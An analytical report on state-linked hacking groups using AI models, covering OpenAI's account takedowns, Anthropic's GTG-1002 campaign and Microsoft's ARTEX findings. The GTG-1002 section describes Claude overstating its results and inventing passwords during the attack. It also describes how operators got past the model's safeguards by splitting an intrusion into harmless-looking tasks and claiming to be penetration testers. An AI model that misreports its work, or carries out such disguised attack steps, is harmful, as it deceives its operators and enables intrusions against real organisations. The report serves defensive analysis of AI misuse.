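In May 2024 an outside source warned OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group that emerged in 2023, was emailing malware to some OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes how the senders posed as ChatGPT users asking for support and attached a file that would display a list of error messages while it installed a program for controlling the computer. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails sent to work addresses. By examining the infrastructure behind the campaign, the company found SweetSpecter's ChatGPT accounts, which used the same infrastructure.

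Some requests from SweetSpecter's accounts, such as those for help with debugging, resembled Salmon Typhoon's. In others that were closer to an attack, the users asked about flaws in particular software, ways to exploit a prominent car manufacturer's systems, and subjects that would interest government employees. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had reported Salmon Typhoon asking how to break into a particular organisation. OpenAI still concluded that its models did not appear to have given SweetSpecter any capability it could not have found in public sources. The only result OpenAI reported was that the emails to its own staff failed, although it said the group was also targeting governments around the world.

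The closest match to Salmon Typhoon came in June 2025. OpenAI closed accounts that used infrastructure related to APT5 and APT15, two groups that others had already publicly attributed to China. Several users looked up public information on US Special Operations Command, satellite communications, ground station locations, and companies that support the US government's secure networks. They also asked about government identity cards. A 2011 variant of the Sykipot malware was built to get past the Defense Department's smart cards, but OpenAI reported nothing linking these accounts to it.

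Their technical work was broader than anything reported about Salmon Typhoon. They asked for help with running servers, scanning networks, guessing passwords and controlling a fleet of Android phones that posted on social media. One user researched how to automate tests of a network's defences by having a language model read the results of a scan, write the next command and read its output. A few months later, hackers were using a much more elaborate version of this method against real targets.

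OpenAI said the investigation had given it "unusually broad visibility" into how these hackers worked, and it had found "no evidence" of novel capabilities. This supports the 2024 verdict better than the original announcement did, because OpenAI listed many more of the tasks. But OpenAI again asked only whether the hackers could have got the same help elsewhere, not how much time the models saved.

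In October 2025 OpenAI said it had closed a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with a group known to the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint as UTA0388 and UNK_DROPPITCH, respectively. Someone had reportedly also used the email address behind at least one account to send phishing messages. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI thought this was consistent with work for Chinese intelligence.

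These users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and worked on malware. OpenAI judged them competent but unsophisticated. For example, they left implausible contact details in their email signatures and protected their malware's traffic with a single unchanging key. OpenAI concluded that they had mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows" and that the likely benefits included fewer language errors and quicker fixes when something failed. Those benefits would matter to any group that depends on convincing emails, as the Sykipot attackers did.

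The same accounts asked ChatGPT how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, a family of Chinese models. OpenAI could not tell whether they had done so, or with which model. It was increasingly finding groups that combined several companies' models, which lets each company see only part of a group's activity. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. OpenAI used details that Anthropic published in 2025 to link an influence operation on Claude to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. This was possible only because both companies had found the activity and one had described it in detail.

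All three cases are consistent with the 2024 conclusion that the models gave hackers no important new ability. They are not independent confirmations, however, because OpenAI investigated its own product each time and, apart from its remarks on efficiency in October 2025, asked the same narrow question.

### AI that carries out the attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Human operators chose a target, and the system divided the attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their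 clients' defences.

Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords on other systems. It also sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools and wrote most of its own code to connect them to Claude.

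The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the task.

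Those times come closer than anything published in 2024 to measuring the labour a model saves. They are still incomplete, because they compare human minutes with machine hours, not with the hours a human team would have needed, and they seem to leave out the work of building the system. Checking Claude's results also added work, since it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

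There are good reasons to doubt the headline figure. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and did not define a unit of "tactical work". Ordinary scanning programs also perform many operations a second without AI, so AI may have accounted for a large share of the activity but much less of the skill. The company named no victims, did not explain how it tied the group to the Chinese state, and published no server addresses or other technical traces that outsiders could check. It also had a commercial interest, as Microsoft did in 2024, because it sells AI and urged security teams to use AI for defence.

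Even if Claude did only half of what Anthropic described, it was still exploiting flaws and moving through live networks, two of the tasks for which OpenAI had found GPT-4 no better than existing tools. Microsoft's comparison of Salmon Typhoon's questions to ordinary searches would not fit this campaign. The campaign shows that by late 2025 the companies' assessment no longer described what AI could do for a well-resourced group, though it does not show that they misjudged what happened in 2023, when the models were weaker.

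In March 2026, Microsoft wrote that it had seen hackers experimenting with AI agents but had "not yet observed" this "at scale". It thought unreliable results and the risks to an operation were holding hackers back.

### ARTEX

Seven months later, Microsoft reported in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) that a group it calls Storm-0940 had used ARTEX, a system of AI agents, to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing computers. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's account of Microsoft's findings, *Microsoft, Çin bağlantılı aktörün yapay zeka kullanarak yüzlerce kuruluşu hedef aldığını belirtti*, describes Storm-0940 as linked to the Chinese state and says that it targeted hundreds of organisations in September 2026. The targets included aerospace and defence companies. In many of the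 attacks the group gained privileged access to the victim's cloud systems, in some cases less than three hours after selecting the target.

A Chinese engineer had released ARTEX that summer as a tool for defenders to test their own networks. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published in November, names six groups that had abused it, including the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon. US agencies believe Salt Typhoon was behind the 2024 breaches of at least nine telecommunications companies.

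Microsoft's judgment of uplift was similar to the one it made in 2024. It said that the groups used ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows", and Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, quotes its finding that the tool "does not introduce new attack techniques". But Microsoft also said that ARTEX could go from reconnaissance to lasting, privileged access "in a matter of minutes". If an attack that once took days now takes hours, defenders may not notice it until the damage is done, even if they know every technique involved. The absence of new techniques had sounded reassuring in 2024, but by late 2026 attackers could go after hundreds of targets in a month without them.

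ARTEX is fast, but it does not hide its activity by default, and Greig reports that defenders can recognise it by sudden bursts of varied requests. Joe Lin, chief executive of the offensive security firm Twenty, said that ARTEX's users were "trading off on stealth" and on depth. This could make the tool less attractive to a group that wants to stay inside a network for years. Salmon Typhoon's questions about concealment suggest that it cared about staying hidden, so it might benefit less than Storm-0940 from such a tool.

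Less is known about the suspected use of ARTEX against US federal agencies. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that officials thought China-linked hackers were probably behind several recent breaches, though they were surer of some than others. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the officials were quite confident about the breach of an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) reports that some officials and experts also thought such hackers had probably used ARTEX against the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department.

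The press reports relay suspicions about China but do not tie the breaches to a particular group. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and that Beijing generally denies such allegations. The officials thought AI had most likely allowed several intrusions in quick succession, but it was unclear how significant the breaches were. These breaches are therefore weaker evidence of uplift than the Storm-0940 campaign, even though the victims are better known.

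None of these reports names Salmon Typhoon. That is only weak evidence that the group has given up on AI, because it may be using models that nobody monitors, or a company may have found it under another name. Anthropic did not match GTG-1002, its own label, to any group that other firms track, and Storm-0940 is a temporary Microsoft name. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, told the New York Times that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy" a better tool. Salmon Typhoon's early interest in language models fits that description.

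### What closing accounts can still achieve

A company can close accounts only on models that it runs itself. Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model, because its maker publishes the model's numerical parameters. Some users whose accounts OpenAI linked to APT5 and APT15 had asked ChatGPT for help setting up DeepSeek, an open-weight model, on their own machines. OpenAI could close their ChatGPT accounts, but any copy of DeepSeek they had already installed would keep working.

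The method that exposed Salmon Typhoon also does not work on private copies, because no AI company has records to search. Hackers do not need to own the hardware either. Ticong reports that the China-linked hackers whom Google found running AI in breached clouds were using their victims' computing power. In such a case, the victim or its cloud provider has the best chance of noticing.

ARTEX has no model of its own and uses outside ones, according to an FBI advisory that Constantin describes. A company that finds ARTEX using its model can cut off the account, but the operator may be able to connect a different model. Removing the tool itself is harder because other people had copied its public code by the time the developer took it down in October 2026, and at least one Chinese company now sells access to a version.

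Closing accounts can still deprive hackers of a better model than any they can run themselves. GTG-1002's operators could have used an open-weight model without inventing a cover story or exposing their work to an American company. They chose Claude anyway, which suggests they thought it was worth the risk. Anthropic closed their accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation and notified affected organisations where it considered this appropriate. Such bans become less useful as the best open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

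The investigation that leads to a ban can be more useful than the ban itself. In another case from June 2025, a malware developer pasted faulty code into ChatGPT, which revealed to OpenAI the servers that controlled the malware. OpenAI then worked with the company hosting the code to take it down. But once OpenAI closes an account, it can no longer see the user's work there, and the user may soon return. OpenAI believed that the operators of a Philippine influence campaign had tried several times to return after it banned them.

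Bans therefore hinder hackers most when they need the strongest available model, for example to run an attack with little supervision. They hinder translation, background research and simple debugging much less, because a weaker model can handle these tasks well enough. These tasks make up most of the uses that OpenAI and Microsoft reported for Salmon Typhoon in 2023, so closing its accounts today would probably disrupt the group less than it did then.
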